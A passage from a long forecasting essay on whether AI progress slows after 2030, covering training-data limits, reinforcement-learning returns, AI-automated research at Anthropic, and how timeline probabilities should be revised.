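| 2030: 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 820 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 2,000 trillion |

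The largest datasets developers have disclosed are much smaller. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, but much of that is junk.

Developers can make up some of the difference by training on the same text several times. A 2023 study found that about five passes through a dataset were nearly as good as five times as much new text, and that up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. Five passes through 40 trillion tokens give 200 trillion, roughly enough for the training runs of 2026. By 2028 even 15 passes would not be enough for the sparse models in the table, so text is likely to run short in 2027 or 2028.

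The study used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, and repeating larger ones as many times may not work as well. One commenter on Nesov's essay argued that ten thousand descriptions of churches already repeat the same lesson many times. Another replied that ordinary scaling laws already include this redundancy, and that larger datasets still help because they contain more examples of rare things. More encouragingly, the study found that training twice on the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia worked better than training once on the whole dataset.

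No shortage of training data is visible yet. Anthropic's Mythos improved a great deal, probably because of a larger pretraining run, but five or six passes over the available data are still enough for a run of that size. Models pretrained on ten times as much compute will be the real test of whether data is running short.

### What could replace new text

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the data available by 2030 went as high as 20 quadrillion tokens, largely because it included images and video. Nobody has shown that video can replace text at that scale. A model predicting text chooses among perhaps 65,000 tokens, while a frame of video has far more possibilities, most of them irrelevant to what is happening in the scene.

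Models can also write their own training data. A model that trains on its own unfiltered output gets worse. In mathematics and programming, however, a developer can have a model attempt a problem a hundred times, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on them. The next model solves some problems on its first attempt that used to take a hundred, and the developer can repeat the process with harder ones. This works best where a computer can check the answers, so it helps less in subjects such as history or business strategy.

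If compute growth slows, the need for text will also grow more slowly. If compute grows 1.56x a year, the pace in Todd's pessimistic case for chips, the text needed for the largest training run grows only 1.25x a year. But the second 2,000-fold increase in compute, which Nesov projects for the decades after 2028, would still require 45 times as much text as the first. He therefore expects it to improve pretraining less than the first did, unless researchers find methods that learn more from each token. Such methods are possible in principle, since people learn from far less text than models do.

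### Reinforcement learning after its cheap growth

Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check the answers, so it can keep using more compute after text runs short. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that developers' initial scale-up had increased the compute used for it about a millionfold by November 2025, while total training compute no more than doubled.

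That took little extra compute only while reinforcement learning was small. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, or by 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. xAI appeared to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it.

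Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the returns to reinforcement learning are also poor. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show how scores on a mathematics competition rose with more compute for reinforcement learning or for inference, which here means letting the trained model think for longer. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning compute would therefore need to increase 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

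Later models fit the same pattern. OpenAI's o3 probably had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and it reached the same scores with about a third as many tokens. Earlier studies suggest that 100 times as much pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, improves performance as much as using 1,000 times as much inference. Ord estimates that matching that step would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, if reinforcement learning has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain.

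This is partly because reinforcement learning gives a model little information. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

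A commenter on *How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025), the forum version of the paper, pointed out that a constant loss of information can't explain the pattern, because it would multiply the compute needed for every gain by the same factor without changing the number of tenfold increases needed. But answers also get longer during training. In DeepSeek's R1, they grew steadily from 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the compute used per training step rises in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. That would double the number of tenfold increases in compute needed.

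The commenter expected reinforcement learning to need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, instead of Ord's three. The difference matters more after a slowdown:

| Orders of magnitude needed, compared with pretraining | Increase that matches 100x more pretraining | Years at 5x a year | Years at 1.56x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as many | 1,000x | 4.3 | 16 |
| Twice as many | 10,000x | 5.7 | 21 |
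| Three times as many (Ord) | 1,000,000x | 8.6 | 31 |

These times assume that reinforcement learning methods stay the same, but those methods have been improving. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites a small-scale study in which each tenfold increase in compute raised scores more than twice as much with a better method as with the one DeepSeek used. Epoch also considers Ord's evidence thin because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. That objection is only partly fair, because OpenAI later published a version with relative numbers, which confirmed Ord's reading.

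### Nesov's reply, and the results of 2026

A reply to Ord, probably by Nesov since it uses his figures, accepts that reinforcement learning may scale worse but disputes how much this matters. It argues that while pretraining can still grow, developers can rely on it for general improvement and use reinforcement learning for skills that text doesn't teach. Even if 5% of compute were the best share for reinforcement learning when training skills that both methods teach, a company might use 70% to get the skills that pretraining can't provide. Reinforcement learning's poor returns would start to hold back overall progress when text ran out, which the reply expected at 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, the range the largest runs are now in.

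Nesov had his own doubts about reinforcement learning. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a test by Yue and colleagues, who gave models many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them at between eight and 400 attempts, depending on the type of problem. This suggests that reinforcement learning made models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do, in which case pretraining would still set the upper limit on what they could do.

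That limit matters less for long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish about one attempt in 38,000. If training raises its reliability to 99% a step, it will finish 37% of attempts. Training has then made the task practical, even though the model could already do each step. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has let models solve many METR tasks that no amount of inference could solve before.

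The results of 2026 make a low ceiling seem unlikely. OpenAI's internal model solved more than 100 open mathematical problems, and time horizons doubled faster than before. But neither result separates the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of larger models and better methods, and the gains were greatest where computers can check answers. The results are also consistent with Ord's forecast of another jump or two before cheap growth ended. If progress stays as fast through 2027 and 2028 while reinforcement learning compute grows no faster than total compute, Ord probably underestimated the returns to reinforcement learning.

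Ord's other concern is that reinforcement learning pays off mainly by letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. He doubts that ordinary users, who pay about $1 a day, would ever pay more than about $10. He estimates that inference gets about three times cheaper each year, so giving these users 1,000 times as much would take six years at today's price, or four if they paid $10 a day. Epoch AI thinks this burden is temporary, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. Companies may also pay far more than consumers for AI that can do long tasks.

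### How often new methods arrive

AI developers have often found a new source of progress as an old one weakened. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT useful in 2022, reasoning models arrived in 2024, and coding agents became good enough to sell widely in late 2025. Because these advances came a year or two apart, a forecaster might expect new ones at a similar rate in the 2030s.

How often new training methods arrive depends on what counts as new. Only two have given developers a major new way to use compute: large-scale pretraining, from 2018, and reinforcement learning for reasoning, from 2024. If new methods arrive at random, the chance of going five years without one is 8% if they average one every two years, and 43% if they average one every six. If slower growth in compute and staff halved the rate of discovery, those chances would rise to 29% and 66%.

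New methods may also replace old gains instead of adding to them. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* compares AI research to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next, and ten times as many pears the year after, without increasing its total fruit harvest a thousandfold. It cites a comparison in which six years of improvements to the standard language model design reduced the compute needed by a factor of five, or 1.3x a year, while most estimates of algorithmic progress are around 3x a year. However, the comparison leaves out sparse models and everything done after pretraining, and a commenter gave examples of gains that did build on one another for at least three years.

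If Nesov is right, progress would be slow during long periods without a new method. With algorithms improving 1.3x a year and compute growing 1.56x, effective compute would double each year. 80,000 Hours estimates that it grows 12-fold a year during the scale-up. At the slower rate, a 12-fold gain would take 3.5 years. If algorithms still improved 3x a year, it would take 1.6 years.

Learning from experience is an obvious candidate for the next method. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes a July 2026 test in which leading models played a board game 30 times without improving, and scored far below expert humans. Developers might solve this simply by letting models process more text at once. At 40,000 tokens a day, three years of work experience would take 44 million tokens, compared with the one million that leading models could handle in late 2025.

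### AI as the research workforce

AI could also replace the people who look for new methods. Better algorithms would then let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers could find still better algorithms. Whether this would make up for slower compute growth depends on how hard new ideas are to find.

In the research equation used by Whitfill and colleagues, λ/β is lower the faster ideas get harder to find. Keeping their other symbols, let a be the weight of labour in research, and the rest the weight of experiments. If AI does all the research, the labour supply grows with both compute and algorithms, so

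g_A = (λ/β) × [a × (g_A + g_C) + (1 − a) × g_C]

Solving for g_A gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_C / (1 − a × λ/β)

With a at two-thirds and λ/β at 0.95, as before, and compute growing 1.56x a year, algorithms would improve 3.2x a year.

| Value of λ/β | Effect of full automation when compute growth falls to 1.56x a year |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Two years of progress at the old pace takes 2.2–2.7 years |
| 1.0–1.1 | Progress continues at about the old pace |
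| Above 1.5 | Progress keeps accelerating, even without new chips |

If the number of human researchers grew 1.6x a year, the same two years of progress would take 3.9 to 4.8 years. Full automation would therefore remove most of the delay, and a slightly higher value of λ/β would remove all of it. Nobody knows λ/β precisely enough to tell these cases apart. The calculation assumes that AI can do all of the researchers' work, and that extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments.

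### The evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models rated how automated each was. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

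The 26% figure measures how Anthropic's staff work, not how much faster they work. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic also relied on its own product for the ratings. Outside tests have problems too. In July, METR (2026) warned that good results on small research problems may not carry over to the highly optimised methods leading companies use.

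METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Davidson drew on, offers more direct evidence. It found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, but this estimate is very uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3x to 3x. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

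Doubling the pace of overall AI progress requires much more than doubling research labour. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast if compute grew no faster than before. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12 times.

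A tenfold increase would be a lot to expect from a system that leads only a quarter of the work. It would require that tasks still done at human speed made up no more than a tenth of the original working time, so collaboration with Claude would have to save a lot of time on the tasks it doesn't lead. Cotra's estimate could also be too high if experiments matter less than she assumes.

AI may still be weaker at coming up with the most important ideas. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that, on several benchmarks, AI agents made programs faster in shallow ways but did not discover new algorithms. Their judgement is improving, though. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step matched human judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Nesov thinks brilliant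 ideas may be unnecessary, and that a competent AI engineer could make a lot of progress by improving designs through trial and error.

### Experiments and coordination

Trial and error takes compute and time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that the usual equations overstate what a huge number of AI researchers could do. These equations assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up research by the same proportion. But two teams that make the same discovery are no more useful than one, and some experiments can't start until others have finished.

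If every improvement needs a month-long test before researchers can build on it, they can complete only 12 rounds a year, however many of them there are. More chips would let them test more ideas in each round, but only faster chips or shorter tests would give them more rounds. A large workforce also has to divide up the work and avoid repeating it. In August, Anthropic already had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026).

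AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and results instantly and new ones need no training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. After that, if the tools for coordinating them improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard calculation holds. If the tools improve more slowly, progress may accelerate less, or only settle at a faster steady rate. Copies of one model also tend to share the same blind spots. But each AI researcher can also become more capable, which a count of researchers leaves out.

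Researchers have barely measured any of this. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company's compute spending was growing about 4x a year, so a shortage of experiments would have been hard to see.

Automated research can overcome the slowdown only if AI takes over nearly all the work, including choosing what to try, by the time compute growth falls. The research must then keep advancing with far fewer additional experiments, and the gains must extend beyond tasks that computers can check. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that compute would set the pace even in Anthropic's scenario of AI that fully improves itself. Good early evidence would be a leading company's models improving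 at the present rate for a year while its compute grew less than 2x. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in that position yet.

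## Revising the odds if 2030 passes without transformative AI

If 2030 ends without transformative AI, forecasters will have two reasons to lower their odds that it arrives soon after. Compute will probably be growing more slowly, so each year will bring less improvement than a year of the scale-up did. Companies will also have spent trillions of dollars without reaching the goal, which is some evidence that it is further away than it looked.

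### Spreading the probability over compute

AI improves when companies add compute and researchers, not merely because time passes. For this reason, 80,000 Hours doubts the common assumption that, if we don't know when AGI will arrive, it is equally likely to come in the next five years and the five after that. If nobody knows how much compute transformative AI needs, it makes more sense to give each tenfold increase in compute the same chance of producing it. Years when compute grows quickly then get more of the probability.

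Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for "this decade or bust" on these grounds. Dwarkesh Patel used the same slogan in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), but immediately explained that "bust" meant only a lower probability per year. He expects progress after 2030 to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers will already have made the easier discoveries, "so the yearly probability of AGI craters."

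The chance that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before, is its hazard rate. If each tenfold increase in compute has a chance p of producing transformative AI, and compute grows r-fold a year, the hazard rate is

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(log r)

The base-10 logarithm of r is the number of tenfold increases in a year. With p at 15%, which is an illustration and not an estimate:

At 3x a year: 1 − 0.85^0.477 = 7.5%

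At 1.5x a year: 1 − 0.85^0.176 = 2.8%

The yearly chance therefore peaks while compute is growing fastest. If compute grew 3x a year indefinitely from the end of 2026, the total chance would reach 50% in late 2035. If growth instead fell to 1.5x a year at the end of 2030, the total chance would be 27% at that point and would not reach 50% until 2044.

Forecasts built this way also move earlier when compute grows faster than expected. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the example of Tom Davidson's earlier model, which estimated how much effective compute AGI would need and originally gave 2040 as the date for AGI. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with the newer growth rates the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

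The argument applies only to the part of the probability that depends on scaling, as a commenter on Thane Ruthenis' *A Bear Case* points out. If transformative AI depends on an idea that someone could have at any time, slower compute growth matters less.

### Algorithms, priors and nearby thresholds

The example so far counts only physical compute. If algorithms also improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 9x a year during the scale-up, and each year contains twice as many tenfold increases. A forecaster who switches to effective compute must therefore lower the chance per tenfold increase to 7.8% to keep the yearly chance at 7.5%.

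| Period | Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the scale-up | 3x | 3x | 7.5% |
| Afterwards, if algorithms keep improving as before | 1.5x | 3x | 5.2% |
| Afterwards, if algorithms slow in proportion | 1.5x | 1.5x | 2.8% |
| Afterwards, if automated research speeds them up | 1.5x | 6x | 7.5% |

Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithms to slow in proportion to compute, which gives the same 2.8% as counting physical compute alone.

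The prior affects the yearly chance of transformative AI much more than it affects the proportion by which that chance falls when compute growth slows. With a prior of 30% per tenfold increase in physical compute, slowing growth from 3x to 1.5x a year cuts the yearly chance from 15.6% to 6.1%. With a prior of 5%, the chance falls from 2.4% to 0.9%, which is also a drop of a little over 60%.

The shape of the prior also matters. Suppose a forecaster is sure that transformative AI needs at most four more tenfold increases and considers every point in that range equally likely. The first increase then has a 25% chance of producing it. If two increases pass without transformative AI, the third has a 50% chance, because only two remain. Slower growth would then cut the yearly chance from 24% to 9%, still above the 7.5% in the original example.

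That depends on being right about the upper limit. One popular candidate was the compute needed to train a human brain, and 80,000 Hours says leading models may be passing that level about now. A forecaster who expected transformative AI at that level should soon move the probability to higher levels of compute or to undiscovered methods.

A slowdown in compute growth matters least to someone who has good reason to think the threshold for transformative AI is close. If the next tenfold increase in compute has a 60% chance of reaching that threshold, the yearly chance is 35% when compute grows 3x a year and still 15% when it grows 1.5x a year.

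One way to judge closeness is by how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used this to predict an automated coder, which they define as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, so

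log 19 / log 2 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months

which gives May 2028. If a slowdown instead began when the speed-up had reached 10-fold, and each doubling then took 15 months, an automated coder would still arrive 16 months later. The weak point is the measurement. An internal survey at Anthropic gave a fourfold speed-up in April, while a METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought its figures were too low.

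### What non-arrival would show

When compute grows more slowly, each tenfold increase takes longer. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2030, forecasters should also revise the probability that the next tenfold increase will produce it.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives equal weight to two views. On the optimistic view, current methods will produce transformative AI with enough compute, and each tenfold increase has a 28% chance of being enough. On the pessimistic view, current methods lack something essential, and the chance is 2%. Averaging the two gives the next tenfold increase a 15% chance of success.

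| Tenfold increases since 2026 without success | Probability of the optimistic view | Chance of success in the next one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% |
| One | 42% | 13% |
| Two | 35% | 11% |

At 3x a year, two tenfold increases take a little over four years. Most of the fall in the yearly chance in this example comes from slower growth, which alone would cut it from 7.7% to 3.0%. The evidence from two failures would cut it further, to 2.2%.

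This changes for someone who was confident of early success. If the optimistic view had given each tenfold increase an 80% chance of success, two failures would reduce the probability that the view is correct from 50% to 4%. Forecasters who now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 would have to revise their odds much more in 2031 than those who never expected it.

The update depends on how much compute companies actually used, so the cause of the delay matters.

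If chips ran short, companies would have tested less of the range than planned, and the odds that the next tenfold increase in compute produces transformative AI would hardly change. AI would continue to improve in the 2030s as fast as chipmakers could expand production. A shortage of money would lower the odds more if investors withdrew because AI was not earning enough. In the sceptical case that Todd describes, AI automates the tasks whose results are easy to check and then stops attracting new customers. Free models catch up, profit margins fall, and companies can no longer pay for larger training runs. Rental prices for chips would help distinguish the two shortages, since they rise when chips are scarce and fall when demand is weak.

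Governments or companies might also slow AI on purpose. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, or at least for developers to "pace" their work substantially. They argue that companies are not on track to ensure that an AI capable of replacing their researchers would share human goals, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and colleagues similarly recommend a longer delay, of ten years. The AI Futures Project has also begun to model policies that limit the compute available for AI development.

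If such a policy succeeded, the absence of transformative AI in 2031 would be almost no evidence of how hard it is to build. The odds for the 2030s would depend on how long the agreement lasted and whether it covered chip production. Suppose governments held training runs at a fixed size for five years while the world's compute stock kept growing 1.5x a year, or 7.6-fold in total. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could use the extra compute almost at once. At a 15% chance of transformative AI per tenfold increase in compute, that would put a 13% chance into a short period. An agreement that also stopped chip production would prevent this buildup.

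A war or recession would mostly delay the years of fast compute growth. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. Todd thinks new American factories could restore the supply of chips within a couple of years. That looks optimistic, because a leading-edge factory normally takes four or five years to build, but he also notes that a war with China might lead to massive investment in AI. A recession would leave the factories intact, so compute could grow quickly again once investors returned. In either case, the yearly chance of transformative AI might be higher in the mid-2030s than in 2030.

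The most discouraging result would be that compute grew as planned and models still lacked important abilities. Dwarkesh Patel thinks the main obstacle is that models don't learn on the job as people do. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would be able to learn this way in any white-collar job by 2032. If much larger models still couldn't do this in 2031, forecasters should put less weight on compute and more on new methods. According to 80,000 Hours, advances as fundamental as deep learning have occurred roughly once a decade. If such advances arrive at random and one in three would be enough for transformative AI, the yearly chance from new methods is about 3%, roughly the same as the chance from compute in the slow case above. Patel is still optimistic about later decades because he expects AI to become far more valuable as soon as someone solves on-the-job learning.

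These causes could easily occur together. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argued in 2025 that the most credible reasons for growth to leave the trend before 2030 were social, such as a change in investors' mood. If that is right and growth falls short, the absence of transformative AI by 2030 will probably be weak evidence about what more compute could have achieved.

### Current forecasts

In October 2026 Todd gave a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years. He gave 30% to a medium scenario, in which progress starts to slow around 2029 but AI still has those effects before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a world that looks fairly normal for decades. He said these numbers could move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, and that they assumed no major pause.

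The AI Futures Project forecasts narrower milestones. One is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Another is a top-expert-dominating AI, which matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, estimates when AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development.

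| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development | 2032 (median) |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
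| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | Transformative effects | 70% before 2036 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The August dates are medians, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets. They assume companies go as fast as technically feasible, and the November forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments imposed a pause in 2027, a missed date would not count against these forecasts.

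These forecasts have also changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August, it was November 2027. The November update followed METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7x speed-up. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then at less than 4%. Their simpler extrapolations put a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Because the forecast moved this far on one uncertain estimate, it could easily move back.

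The AI Futures Project's model includes slower growth in both compute and research staff. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo again said they expected both to slow. Allowing for this made the project's December 2025 forecast for full coding automation about a year later. It has little effect on the November forecast, because most of the probability now falls before compute growth is likely to slow. Halstead noted in August that the model's compute figures were from December and that he had since become more optimistic about investment. SemiAnalysis later cut its 2028 forecasts, which is a reason for less optimism.

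METR's model states its compute assumption explicitly. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and 2x in 2030, and growth then declines steadily to 1.25x in 2058. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and grows 10% a year after that. The model assumes that people remain the bottleneck on tasks AI can't do. If f is the share of tasks that AI has automated, people can concentrate on the rest, and research labour becomes more productive by a factor of

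1 / (1 − f)

At 50% automation this factor is 2, and at 99% it is 100. Kwa assumed that AI never automates everything, which makes the forecast more cautious. He found that the date moves past 2036 only if automation is slow and returns to research diminish steeply. He suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers by then unless someone deliberately slows AI or progress hits a wall. By a wall he means slower growth in compute and staff around 2030, no breakthroughs, and no useful new ways to spend resources.

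Many forecasters expect the first of those conditions to hold. METR's path also has compute growing about 52-fold from the start of 2030 to the end of 2035, compared with only 14-fold in Todd's pessimistic case for chips, where it grows 1.56x a year. Kwa's conclusion that arrival after 2036 is unlikely would be stronger if it also held on the slower path.

*The case for multidecade AI timelines*, by Ege Erdil for Epoch AI, is probably the most influential case against AGI arriving soon, according to 80,000 Hours. Erdil still expects AI to transform society, but over something like 30 years. A slowdown in compute growth makes such a forecast easier to defend. With a 15% chance per tenfold increase in compute and growth falling to 1.5x after 2030, the median date was 2044, even though compute kept growing and the chance per tenfold increase never fell.

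### How sharp the drop would be

The summary "AGI by 2030 or much later" exaggerates what these forecasts imply. If 2029 ends without transformative AI, Todd's split implies a 50% chance that it arrives before 2036, because 30 of the remaining 60 percentage points fall in that period. His yearly chance averages about 15% until the end of 2029 and 11% over the next six years. If the fast scenario runs until the end of 2030 instead, the yearly chance doesn't fall in the early 2030s. Todd acknowledges in a note that it would be more precise to give separate chances for the next five years, the 2030s and the 2040s, each probably lower than the one before.

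Halstead's forecast shows such a gradual decline. The AI Futures Project's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. With the 90th percentile in January 2050, that gives:

| Period | Chance of arrival, if not before | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 to end of 2029 | 60% | 24% |
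| 2030 to 2034 | 50% | 13% |
| 2035 to 2049 | 50% | 4.5% |

The yearly chance of transformative AI roughly halves after 2029, and the larger drop comes in the mid-2030s. These figures reflect both slower compute growth and doubts about the model, so they don't show the effect of compute alone.

Trends in the inputs to AI progress suggest that the yearly odds of transformative AI would fall gradually. If each tenfold increase in compute brings a 15% chance, METR's compute path implies odds of 6.5% a year until 2029, 4.8% in 2030, 4.3% in 2035 and 3.8% in 2040. Epoch AI expects longer construction times to slow compute growth gradually. Progress also lags behind compute, because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. The same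 commenter guessed, with low confidence, that even if companies stopped adding chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half.

A sharp drop in the odds would require several things to happen at about the same time, such as a fall in investment and a failure of automated research. Forecasters should therefore lower the odds in steps as evidence of each appears, and shouldn't treat the end of 2030 as a deadline.

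### Arrival in 2029 or 2036

The date of arrival would also affect what happened next. Suppose compute triples every year through 2029 and then grows by 50% a year. An AI that could automate research and arrived at the end of 2036 would have 17 times as much compute available as one that arrived at the end of 2029. On METR's path, the difference would be almost 100-fold. But the stock of compute would be growing by only 50% a year in 2036, rather than tripling as it was in 2029.

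A larger stock of chips would let the later AI run more copies of itself and more experiments. In METR's simulations, human and AI programmers together have much less compute per programmer than today if full automation comes around 2030, but about as much as today if it comes around 2035. More chips could also shorten training runs. The AI Futures Project found that very fast progress became less likely once its model included the time needed to train a new AI with each improvement.

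Even so, when a superhuman coder arrives early in the AI Futures Project's model, progress afterwards tends to be faster. Once AI does all the research, and if only its research judgement improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last in the median simulation. In 17% of simulations, each doubling takes at most about 70% as long as the last. That share rises to 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027.

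If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months when each is 30% shorter than the last, and 45 months when each is 20% longer. Weak compute growth in 2036 would hurt most in the slower case, because AI progress there fades without new chips.

Kokotajlo doubts that a late arrival of transformative AI would mean slow progress. He suggests the change could be extremely fast, because vast amounts of compute would have accumulated and the first methods to succeed would probably use it inefficiently. Researchers could then make large gains by improving those methods, without waiting for more chips.

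Which effect is stronger probably depends on why transformative AI was late. In the model, late arrival often means that AI research is hard to automate or that good ideas are running out, and either would also slow progress afterwards. A deliberate pause would imply neither. If chipmakers kept producing during the pause, Kokotajlo's argument would be strongest, and change after the pause could be faster than it would have been in 2029. If AI was late because years of additional compute had not produced the missing abilities, slow progress would be more likely, unless the solution was a new method that used the existing chips far better.

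AI might also speed up chip production. Halstead thinks automating hardware research would make it quite unlikely that going from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI would take more than five years. Automating this research would reduce the disadvantage of an automated coder arriving when chip production was growing slowly, although new factories and EUV machines would still take years to build.

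## Describing the 2030s after a slowdown

If 2030 ends without transformative AI and compute is growing more slowly, a forecaster can calculate how much compute the next ten years would add by compounding an assumed growth rate. The future price of using AI is harder to estimate, and predictions about which companies survive or how jobs change are mostly conjecture.

### Compute in 2035 and 2040

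Nesov expected compute to grow 1.4x a year if spending stopped rising, and later settled on about 1.55x. Growth of 1.2x would mean that spending stalls and chips also improve more slowly than they have so far.

| Growth per year after 2030 | Compute in 2035 (2030 = 1) | Compute in 2040 (2030 = 1) | Time the ten-year gain would take at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 2.5 | 6.2 | 1.3 years |
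| 1.4x | 5.4 | 29 | 2.4 years |
| 1.55x | 8.9 | 80 | 3.2 years |

These figures are for the computing power of the chips sold each year, or of the largest training system if its share of those chips stays constant. The world's total stock of computing power would grow more. If the stock doubles in 2030 and no chips are retired after that, the stock in 2040 will be 50 times its 2030 size with sales growing 1.4x a year, or 17 times with sales growing 1.2x a year.

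### Whether chips keep improving when spending stalls

The 1.4x rate is based on the assumption that each dollar will keep buying more computing power even after chip sales stop growing. One objection is that improvement could fall almost to zero if research budgets stop growing. Chipmakers pay for research out of sales, and each improvement has taken more research than the last.

That overstates the effect, because a flat research budget still pays for research. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithms gives a rough idea of the result when applied to chips. If doubling research spending doubles the pace of discovery, and spending then stays constant, price-performance after t years will have improved by a factor of

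(1 + x·t)^(g/x)

Here g is the old growth rate of price-performance and x is the old growth rate of research spending, both as natural logarithms. For improvement of 1.4x a year, g is 0.336. The size of x is a guess, so here are two values:

Research had grown 10% a year: (1 + 0.095 × 10)^3.53 = 10.6 times better after ten years

Research had grown 30% a year: (1 + 0.262 × 10)^1.28 = 5.2 times better after ten years

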